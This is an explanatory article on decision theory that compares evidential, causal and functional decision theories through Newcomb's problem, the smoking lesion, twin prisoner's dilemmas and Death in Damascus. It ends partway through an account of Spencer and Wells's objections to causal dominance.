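# Logical causation and ordinary causation in decision theory: can it be rational to choose a theory that leads to a worse outcome?

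## Newcomb's problem and what it means to cause an outcome

Decision theory is the study of how a person ought to choose, given what she wants and how likely she thinks each result is. Its two main versions agree about almost every everyday choice. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, an imagined case in which a reliable predictor has already guessed what a person will do and has put money in two boxes based on that guess. People who take both boxes nearly always get a thousand dollars, and people who take only one nearly always get a million. Many philosophers know this and still think that taking both is right, and a carefully developed theory supports them. It is hard to say whether that theory made its followers poorer, mostly because it is unclear what "made" means here.

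### The boxes

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick put it into print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this, and she knows that no physical influence runs from her choice back to the boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible results in a table like this one:

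| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists say that one act "dominates" another when it does better in every column. But a good predictor is usually right, and when it is right, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000.

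Nozick thought both lines of reasoning were powerful, and that the problem was to explain what is wrong with one of them. Letters from readers of *Scientific American* did not settle it for him. Martin Gardner printed Nozick's survey of the first 148 letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the writers, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, 5 proposed some way of cheating, and 17 thought that the situation or the predictor could not exist.

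### Two ways to compute an expected utility

An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants it. For simplicity, this section treats one dollar as one unit of utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is if the agent performs the act. Theorists often read these probabilities as the agent's own degrees of belief, or credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Theorists agree on this much, but they disagree about what "if the agent performs the act" means.

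Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she shouldn't study. Her argument has the same form as the case for two-boxing, but it is a bad argument because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole disagreement between the two theories to the meaning of "independent" here. Evidentialists require the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, so that learning which act the agent performs would not change her credence in any state. Causalists require them to be causally independent. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice but far from probabilistically independent of it.

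Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore uses conditional probability. Write P(S | A) for the agent's credence in state S given that she performs act A:

EU-evidential(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Richard Jeffrey gave this theory its classic form. David Lewis, opening *Causal decision theory* (1981), admired its simplicity and power but observed that it leaves causal relations out altogether. In Lewis's version of causal decision theory (CDT), K stands for a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does:

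EU-causal(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The weights in Lewis's formula are not conditional on A, so the agent's act does not change them, even when it is excellent evidence about which K is true.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The evidential formula gives:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

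The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. If its accuracy is q, the conditional expectation is 1,000,000q dollars for one-boxing and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q dollars for two-boxing. One-boxing therefore has the higher expectation whenever q exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Many of Nozick's correspondents calculated this threshold themselves, but he pointed out that it holds only for someone whose utility is linear in money.

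In the causal formula, the only unknown is the agent's credence, p, that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so it is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is.

Now take an agent who is about to two-box and knows it. She ought to be 99% confident that the opaque box is empty, so her p is 0.01, and the causal formula values her act at $11,000. That is the evidential figure too. She has no illusions about how much she will get, and followers of the two theories can agree on it to the dollar. They disagree about the alternative she is passing up. An evidentialist prices it at $990,000 and a causalist at $10,000. (Hence Lewis's answer, in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, to one-boxers who taunt two-boxers with their poverty: two-boxers never had a choice about the million.)

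### Holding the past fixed

The $10,000 comes from asking what would have happened if the agent had taken one box, and there is more than one way to make that supposition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example from the Second World War. Suppose that Germany had acquired nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened then, the likely answer is that Hitler would have used them. If we instead add the supposition to everything we already believe, including that he used no such weapons, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped him. Philosophers call the first kind of supposition subjunctive and the second indicative. EDT uses conditional probability, which corresponds to indicative supposition, while CDT uses subjunctive supposition.

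Subjunctive suppositions are vague. Lewis (1979) argued that people ordinarily resolve the vagueness by supposing that the past would have been the same even if the present had been different. Reasoning from a different present to a different past is called "backtracking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against it with the example of a woman at the edge of a cliff, who should not suppose that if she were to jump, she would have a parachute. It may well be true that she would never jump without one, but that gives her no good reason to jump.

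Decision theorists mostly say that an act causes an outcome when, roughly, the outcome would not have come about without the act, holding the past fixed. A two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 found the opaque box empty, so if we hold the past fixed, she would have got nothing by one-boxing. On a backtracking reading, if she had one-boxed, she would have been the kind of person who one-boxes, the predictor would have noticed, and she would be a millionaire. Lewis claimed that people ordinarily understand such sentences in the first way. That alone doesn't show that an agent facing a good predictor should deliberate in that way, and a one-boxer can accept Lewis's account of ordinary usage while asking for a further argument.

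A causal graph, which has a node for each relevant variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, makes the same idea more mechanical. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's earlier state of mind to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. Her winnings depend on the act and the contents together. Someone who merely observes the act learns something about the state of mind behind it, and so about the contents. *Intervening* on the act instead means erasing every arrow that points into it, setting it to one-boxing or two-boxing, and recomputing only the variables downstream. With the arrow from her state of mind erased, the act carries no information about the contents, so the million is equally probable under either setting. Causal decision theorists who use these graphs treat a choice as an intervention. As Gallow notes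 in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, they stipulate that everything stays fixed except the choice and whatever it causally influences.

CDT is a family of theories that differ in how much they assume about what would have happened. The simplest version multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that outcome would result", then adds up the results. Gallow shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent is offered, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both get probability zero. The sum is then zero, so a bet that is sure to lose money looks harmless. Lewis avoided this by assuming only that there are facts about what the *chances* would be. The difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem,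 because the contents of the box determine what each choice would yield.

### The smoking lesion

Much of the appeal of CDT comes from cases in which acting on correlations looks silly. The standard one is the smoking lesion, which the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists as "Fisher's smoking gene problem". In this case, contrary to fact, smoking is harmless. An inborn condition (a lesion in some versions, a gene in others) causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does not cause it. The question is whether an agent who knows all this and would enjoy smoking should abstain.

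*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to the case. Smoking is worth 1 to her without cancer and −9 with it, while abstaining is worth 0 without cancer and −10 with it. Smoking is worth one unit more whether or not she has the disease. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. The evidential expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × −9 + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × −10 + 0.8 × 0 = −2. So EDT recommends that she give up something she enjoys to avoid bad news about a condition she already has or lacks. In the causal calculation, her credence in cancer is the same for both acts, so smoking comes out one unit better, just as two-boxing came out $1,000 better.

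Most people think that she should smoke in this case. Nozick used a similar case, in which a man who may have inherited a gene for both a fatal disease and an inclination toward scholarship considers becoming a baseball player to make it less likely that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". He concluded from the case that a probabilistic link between act and state is not enough to defeat dominance; the act has to influence the state.

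Evidentialists reply that if the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire before she decides. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes. Her two conditional credences are then equal, so EDT also permits her to smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of the desire. It works well for agents who know their own desires and choose on the basis of them, but less well for agents who don't know their own motives.

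The smoking case shows that an act's correlation with a good outcome is not always a reason to do it, which is a serious problem for any simple argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up rich. But Nozick warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by pointing to an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also change the right answer. One obvious difference here is that the predictor's forecast may depend on how the chooser reasons, while the smoker's gene does not.

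### Acts, dispositions and procedures

"Was it rational to two-box?" can be a question about three things: the *act* of taking both boxes on this occasion, with the money already in place; the agent's *disposition*, her standing tendency to choose one way or the other, which she had before the predictor looked at her; or her *decision procedure*, the rule or computation that takes her situation as input and returns a choice. A disposition is distinct from a procedure because people with different procedures can share a disposition. One person may one-box because she has calculated conditional expectations, and another because her parents taught her not to be greedy.

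Some of Nozick's correspondents partly recognized the difference between an act and a disposition to act. They said that if the predictor was still observing them when they began to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. But a disposition that exists early enough for the predictor to detect it is an ordinary cause of what goes into the box. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box if there is still time, and that a two-boxer prepared badly. She denies, however, that this makes one-boxing the rational act once the boxes are full.

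David Gauthier at one time held that if someone reasonably acquired a disposition because it would make her life go better, then acting on it is rational. Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), objected that it could be beneficial to be disposed to carry out one's threats without its being rational to carry them out. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* has a simpler example, in which someone earns a reward whenever she honestly believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The argument is still fallacious, even though the reward may be worth having. These examples show that an act is not automatically rational just because the disposition behind it is beneficial. They leave room for a theory that evaluates the decision procedure directly, such as functional decision theory. As *Newcomb's Problem* puts it, defenders of this theory would have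 the agent decide as though she were choosing the output of her decision algorithm.

The claim that a theory "leads to a worse outcome" may mean that people whom a predictor recognises as its followers end up poorer than the followers of some other theory. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists end up $999,000 poorer than followers of a theory that recommends one-boxing, whenever the predictor is right about both. The claim may also mean that the act the theory recommends yields less than another act available to the same agent at the same moment, with the same boxes in front of her. By that measure, one-boxing is worse, because she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

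## The case that a decision procedure logically causes outcomes

Suppose two people on opposite sides of the world each type 6288 + 1048 into a working calculator. Both displays will read 7336. Neither calculator affects the other, and it doesn't matter which finishes first, but anyone who sees one display can be almost certain about the other because both depend on the same fact of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a person facing Newcomb's predictor is in a similar position. They treat her decision procedure as a function, which always returns the same choice for the same beliefs, goals and circumstances. A good predictor has already worked out what the function returns, and she works it out herself when she decides.

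Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on it, in the sense that both would behave differently if its output were different. This is more than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian owner had bought a green one. But a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would write something else if it displayed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, and they think a chooser should take all subjunctive dependence into account.

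Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that an ordinary common cause, such as engineers having built both machines to add, is not enough to explain the matching displays. He imagines one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines and knows their full physical state. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of 50%. In an ordinary causal graph, her complete knowledge of both machines would make the two displays independent. She would then have to give a 25% probability to Mongolia showing the first number while Neptune shows the second, yet no sensible person would pay even ten cents for a gamble that wins $100 if that happens.

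To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node to the graph for the computation's output, with an arrow to each display. The node represents an arithmetical fact the observer doesn't know. He concedes that someone who instantly saw every logical consequence of her beliefs would have no such uncertainty. The argument therefore supports limited reasoners using the graph to represent what they don't know, but it doesn't yet show that they should use it to decide what to do.

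### Two copies of one program

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. Whatever her twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting. Two causal decision theorists will therefore defect and get $1,000 each.

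Human twins might differ in some small way, so it helps to suppose that the agents are two copies of one deterministic computer program with exactly the same inputs. They are so far apart that no signal could pass between them before both have chosen, and each cares only about her own money. Unless a machine breaks down, they will do the same thing, down to how long they hesitate. An agent who tries to outwit her copy by doing the opposite will fail, because her copy will try the same trick.

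The payoff rules describe four combinations of choices, but only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur here. The dominance argument depends on the other two. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that her copy will defect. Under the causal formula, defecting is worth $11,000 and cooperating is worth $10,000. But she knows that if she cooperates, her copy will too, and she will get $1,000,000, so it is hard to see why she should base her decision on the $10,000 figure. People who find this persuasive conclude that, for the purpose of deciding, her copy's choice is up to her, even though she has no causal influence on it.

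This case lacks two features that make Newcomb's problem easier to dismiss. First, nobody is rewarding a style of reasoning, since the copy is just another agent with the same choice to make. Second, the argument for cooperating concerns what the agent should do now, not whether she should have become a cooperative person beforehand, and it is as good after the copying as before. A causal decision theorist can still insist that she can't influence her copy's choice and does better by defecting whatever the copy chooses, but she has to say so while knowing that the two of them cannot make different choices.

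### "Cause", "control", "determine" and "depend"

Proponents of this idea have not settled on one word for the relation. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argued that means and ends can be related acausally, so that an act can be worth doing for the sake of something it does not cause. In 2010, Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT), which represents an agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation. His graphs contain arrows from computations to physical events, but he warned readers not to take these arrows for physical causes. He wrote that "our uncertainty about computation exhibits causelike behavior". When he applies the theory to Newcomb's problem, he instead describes the contents of the opaque box as "determined by" the output of the agent's computation.

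Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "causes" in their overview, where they say a rational agent asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" The corresponding question in the abstract uses "yield" instead. When they define the relation, they call it subjunctive dependence and say it is "not necessarily" causal. They put "control" in quotation marks when they answer an objection to it, but they also complain that causal decision theorists fail to see that they can control logically necessary correlations.

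Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, make a stronger claim about control but reserve causation for physical influence. They argue that an agent who controls her own algorithm also controls her twin's, because it is the same algorithm. They write that when a perfect predictor follows an agent wherever she decides to go, her decision determines where the predictor goes, "for logical and not for causal reasons". But they also write that the output of an agent's algorithm "has an effect on" what a predictor does, which is hard to tell apart from causal language.

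"Logical causation" is therefore a loose name for a position that its holders usually state in terms of dependence. The objection that a mathematical function can't cause anything doesn't contradict this position, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to take a view on what kind of thing a computation is. The position requires only that when an agent deliberates by imagining a different choice, she should also imagine a difference in everything that depends on the output of her decision procedure.

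### From the graph to a choice

Functional decision theory (FDT) turns this claim into a calculation. A causal decision theorist who uses graphs intervenes on her act, while a functional decision theorist intervenes one step further back, on the output of her decision function. In Newcomb's problem, she proceeds as follows:

1. She draws a node for the output of her decision function, given her present situation. Its possible values are "one box" and "both boxes".
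2. She draws an arrow from this node to her act and another to the prediction. An arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and arrows run from the contents and the act to her winnings.
3. She sets the node to "one box", updates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else alone. Then she does the same for "both boxes".
4. She computes her expected utility under each setting and chooses the option with the higher figure.

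Write F for the output of her decision function and do(F = A) for the intervention that sets it to A. The formula that Levinstein and Soares give is then:

EU-functional(A) = Σ P(S | do(F = A)) × U(A and S)

The graph version of CDT differs only in where the agent intervenes:

EU-causal(A) = Σ P(S | do(Act = A)) × U(A and S)

Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory as a procedure that an agent could follow:

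FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and E(V | …) is her expected utility. FDT appears on both sides of the equation, which looks circular. But on the right it is only the name of a variable in her model, and she can have a variable for the output of a calculation without knowing its value. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself. (FDT also has an unusual treatment of observations, which change the node on which the agent intervenes. This makes no difference in the standard Newcomb problem, because she sees nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box.)

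Timeless decision theory has the same core. As Yudkowsky describes it, the agent evaluates expected utility conditional on each possible output of the computation she is now carrying out, and returns the best output. In both theories, she is still choosing an act. She considers what would follow if her own procedure reached a different conclusion, rather than comparing it with other procedures she might have had. This differs from Gauthier's argument that an act is rational because it comes from a beneficial disposition.

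With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if a functional decision theorist sets the node to "one box", and 1% likely if she sets it to "both boxes". The two settings are therefore worth $990,000 and $11,000, as they are under EDT, so she takes one box. She changes her probability that the box is full because the prediction is downstream of the node she has set, whereas an evidentialist changes it because her act is evidence about what the box contains.

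The agent might change her mind at the end, because having reasoned this far, she can be 99% sure that the opaque box is full and may want to take the other $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she has to evaluate this new thought in the same way as the old one. The predictor was forecasting her reasoning, including any last-minute change of mind. For her to take both boxes, her decision function would have to return "both boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty.

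The predictor can forecast the agent's choice without running a copy of her. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050, without doing the long calculation. A predictor might likewise leave out details that make no difference to the agent's choice, such as the colour of the walls. For predictors that are sometimes wrong, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. The arrow points this way because changing her computation would change the prediction, but not vice versa. He admits that this solution is somewhat ad hoc, and it leaves open how similar a forecast has to be to the agent's reasoning.

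### Why the same agent smokes

Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they reject dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem but accept it in cases like the smoking lesion. FDT lets them answer that the predictor forms a view about how the agent will choose and the lesion does not.

Yudkowsky supports this with a test that a causal decision theorist can apply to herself. Suppose someone offers her two binding commitments. One, which takes effect before the predictor examines her, would make her take a single box. The other would make her give up smoking in the world where smoking is harmless. She would accept the first because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, and reject the second because it would not affect whether she gets cancer. So the two problems differ even by her own standards. But the test takes place before the prediction, when she already agrees that becoming a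 one-boxer would benefit her.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the smoking case in detail. Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 to people who enjoy it. People with the lesion die of cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. The lesion also makes people love smoking, so those who have it run a decision function with different preferences from everyone else's. The agent cannot tell which function is hers. Take the function that people with the lesion run, and let p be the agent's credence that she has the lesion. Let q be her credence that the other function returns "smoke". The two settings of her function's output are then worth:

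Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 reflects her 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 reflects her 99% chance without it. Neither amount depends on what the function returns, because no arrow runs from its output to the lesion or the cancer. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that this function determines her act and $1,000 is the value of smoking.

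The extra machinery is there because the case is odd. The agent must not know her own desires, and in a population of evidential decision theorists nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation to worry about. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

In Yudkowsky's own version, a gene makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die, against 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. An evidentialist without a tickle defence avoids gum, because people who avoid it usually lack the gene. Yudkowsky supposes that all the carriers decide by the same computation. If one carrier imagines that computation returning "don't chew", she must imagine the other carriers abstaining too. Abstaining would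 then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more of the carriers would die, so she chews.

A blackmail case separates FDT from EDT even when the agent knows her own desires. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends a letter asking her for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so an evidentialist pays. A functional decision theorist refuses, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets such letters but not whether she has termites.

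FDT sometimes favours taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that a predictor makes its forecasts from eye colour alone. A blue-eyed functional decision theorist who knows this takes both boxes, because the forecast does not depend on how she decides.

### Why this is not backward causation

Functional decision theorists say that a choice determines the earlier prediction of it, but they don't claim that people can change the past. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows their theory can accept modern physics and agree that no signal travels from her act to the earlier prediction. If one calculator added two numbers yesterday and another adds the same two numbers today, today's display did not cause yesterday's, but both would have been different if the sum had been different.

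Yudkowsky also thinks the word "change" misleads people here. An egg changes if it is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. The contents of the opaque box don't change in this way while the agent deliberates. Neither does the future, since tomorrow will turn out only one way, yet we still think it worth deciding what to do tomorrow. So the fact that an agent can't change what is in the box doesn't show that she should ignore it when she chooses. This defeats a common version of the case for two-boxing, but a careful causal decision theorist can argue instead that tomorrow's events, unlike the contents of the box, depend causally on the agent's decision.

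Another objection is that nobody can control a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar difficulty. In a deterministic world, an agent can physically perform only one act, but CDT still requires her to compare several. Functional decision theory likewise requires her to compare several outputs of her decision function, although the function can return only one output for a given input. They argue that if determinism doesn't rule out the first comparison, logical necessity doesn't rule out the second.

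Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT is less developed than causal decision theory in some respects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, so an agent who uses FDT must start with a graph that already shows what depends on her function. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about a function returning an output that it cannot return.

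### An act cut off from its source

When a causal decision theorist intervenes on her act, she erases the arrow that connects it to her own decision procedure. She then imagines taking one box while her procedure still selects both and every forecast of it stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a well-functioning calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the predictor is perfect, a two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 will say that she would have got nothing by taking one box, but that could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

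Yudkowsky supports this argument with the example of Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., present the copy with the two boxes, and fill the opaque box according to what the copy does. Andy chooses at 8. Suppose a causal decision theorist named Bob has watched a thousand rounds of a game like this. When he sees the next player take one box, he confidently predicts that she will find a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which his act has no connection to the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should treat himself as a special case.

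Bob can reply that he used the first graph to infer something from what another person did, and uses the second to work out what he would bring about by acting. Most causal decision theorists think that these are different tasks, and that evidentialists go wrong in the smoking case by confusing them. Functional decision theorists accept the distinction between observing and intervening, but disagree with Bob about where he should intervene.

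They also can't object to imagining situations just because they are impossible, since every output an agent considers, except the one her function actually returns, is logically impossible. Yudkowsky admits this, but he thinks it matters that a timeless decision theorist doesn't know, while she is deliberating, which of the situations she imagines are impossible. Bob knows that two faithful runs of the same computation can't give different answers, and he imagines them doing so anyway. This argument is strongest when the predictor is perfect or the copy is exact. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so an act can fail to match the forecast. On the functional view, Bob's mistake in that case is to misjudge how likely a mismatch would be.

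Levinstein and Soares use a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to argue that this mistake can lead to a worse outcome. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city he predicted. He is never wrong about such choices. The man values his life at $1,000. For $1, he can buy a random coin to decide for him, and Death can only guess how it will land. The coin would give him an even chance of surviving instead of certain death. But a causal calculation treats Death's location as independent of what the man does. Whatever probability he assigns to Death being in each city, at least one city appears to offer an even chance of survival or better, which is worth at least $500. The coin is worth $499 after subtracting its price, so he declines it.

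Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of CDT might avoid this result, so they add a case that poses a problem for every standard version. Here the man can also climb Mount Olympus, where Death will be waiting if he predicted the climb. Dying there is worth $500 to the man, because he gets to talk to the gods, while surviving there is worth −$1. Dying in either city is worth nothing, and escaping death in either city is worth $1,000. On Levinstein and Soares's causal table, staying and fleeing are each better than climbing, wherever Death is.

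So a causal decision theorist never climbs, and he dies with nothing when he could have had $500. But this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and a convinced two-boxer can give the same answer here, that climbing would have been worse given where Death already is.

### Why they think a rational theory cannot leave its followers poorer

That answer relies on dominance, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance is a neutral test, because each way of imagining alternatives has its own version of it. Two-boxing does better if we hold fixed the contents of the opaque box, but one-boxing does better if we hold fixed how the prediction depends on the agent's function. Someone who imagined alternatives as an evidentialist does could even say that abstaining dominates smoking. So a causal decision theorist who appeals to dominance is restating her view about what to hold fixed, and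 she needs some other argument for that view. The same is true of a functional decision theorist who appeals to her own version.

Their preferred argument is that people who follow FDT get more of what they want. They suggest that followers of all three theories would therefore be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted it. They argue that it would be strange if a different theory of rationality were correct and parents had reason to hide the textbooks that taught it.

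Proponents of logical causation therefore conclude that it is not rational to adopt or act on a theory whose followers predictably end up with less than the followers of a rival theory. A causal decision theorist will object that two-boxing earned her $1,000 more than one-boxing would have, given the same boxes. Proponents of logical causation reply that she is comparing her choice with one she could not have made, because she had no way to decide differently while leaving a reliable forecast of her decision unchanged.

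Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that losing money always shows a theory to be wrong. A predictor could reward only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and this would be no reason to choose that way in general. They therefore limit their claim to problems they consider fair, where an agent's results depend on what she does in the problem and not on how she decides. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will predictably take only that box, whatever her reasons.

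## The case that only ordinary causes count

A causal decision theorist can agree with almost everything that functional decision theorists observe about predictors and copies. She accepts that one-boxers usually go home with a million dollars, that her exact copy will do whatever she does, and that she won't surprise a good predictor. She denies that any of this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind. The predictor either put the million in the opaque box yesterday or didn't, and she can't change that now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts an act's efficacy, its power to bring about good results, with its auspiciousness, its value as a sign of them. Causal decision theorists think that when the two conflict, a person should choose the more efficacious act.

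### The dominance argument

One-boxers mostly reject the causal formula for expected utility, and two-boxers mostly reject the evidential one, so neither side can persuade the other by calculating expected utility. The standard argument for two-boxing doesn't use expected utility. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, starts with the argument's simplest form: the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so she should take both.

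Reasoning of this form can go badly wrong, as it did for the student who decided not to study. Spencer and Wells describe a moviegoer who meets a trustworthy extortionist in a car park. He will leave her windshield alone if she pays him $10 and smash it if she refuses. Whether the windshield ends up intact or broken, she would rather have kept her $10. Yet she should obviously pay, because a new windshield costs $1,000.

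She would be wrong to compare the two options with the windshield in the same condition, because its condition depends on which option she takes. Spencer and Wells define the *actual value* of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. If the moviegoer refuses to pay and returns to a broken windshield, the actual value of paying is the value of being $10 poorer with an intact windshield, because that is what would have happened if she had paid.

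The argument for two-boxing therefore has to consider only states of the world that the agent knows she can't causally influence. If one option does better than another in every such state, it "causally dominates" the other. In full, the argument is:

1. The opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. The agent knows that her choice has no causal influence on which it contains.
3. Whichever it contains, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
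4. So two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.
5. It is never rational to choose an option that another option causally dominates.
6. So the agent is rationally required to take both boxes.

The rules of the game guarantee the facts about the boxes, so the argument depends on the general principle in step 5, which Spencer and Wells call Causal Dominance. It doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. Even a one-boxer who was certain to get the million would have done better by taking both boxes. Some philosophers think that with an infallible predictor, the agent is simply choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, but Howard Sobel disagreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

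Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out a companion argument that goes back to Nozick. If the agent could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She knows this already, and it seems sensible to do now what she knows she would do with more information. (Functional decision theorists deny that she should take both boxes whatever she saw. They would take only one even with the million in plain view.)

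Kment himself rejects the dominance principle. He borrows a bet from Arif Ahmed in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that she keeps it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
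| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She can't influence the past or the laws, so she can't influence P, and raising her arm is $9 better whether P is true or false. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down. Kment's explanation is that an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts she can't affect. Raising her arm is compatible with those facts only if P is false.

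Kment's rule has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that the facts she can't affect make one of her options 99.99% likely but don't determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that those facts do determine her choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment accepts this jump because there is a similar jump in what she should believe about the box on the assumption that a given option is open to her.

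James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, defends raising the arm in a version of the bet where the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that everything is determined. If the past has determined what she will do, he says, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should consider only the possibility that it hasn't. Kment doubts this, because the past might determine what she does by determining that she genuinely decides to do it.

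### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

Spencer and Wells also reject Causal Dominance, although they are committed two-boxers. In their main counterexample, an agent can press a white button or a black one, with either hand, and she gets whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor who wants to frustrate her has put $100 in the box he expects her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. But the predictor scanned only half of her brain, so he correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones.

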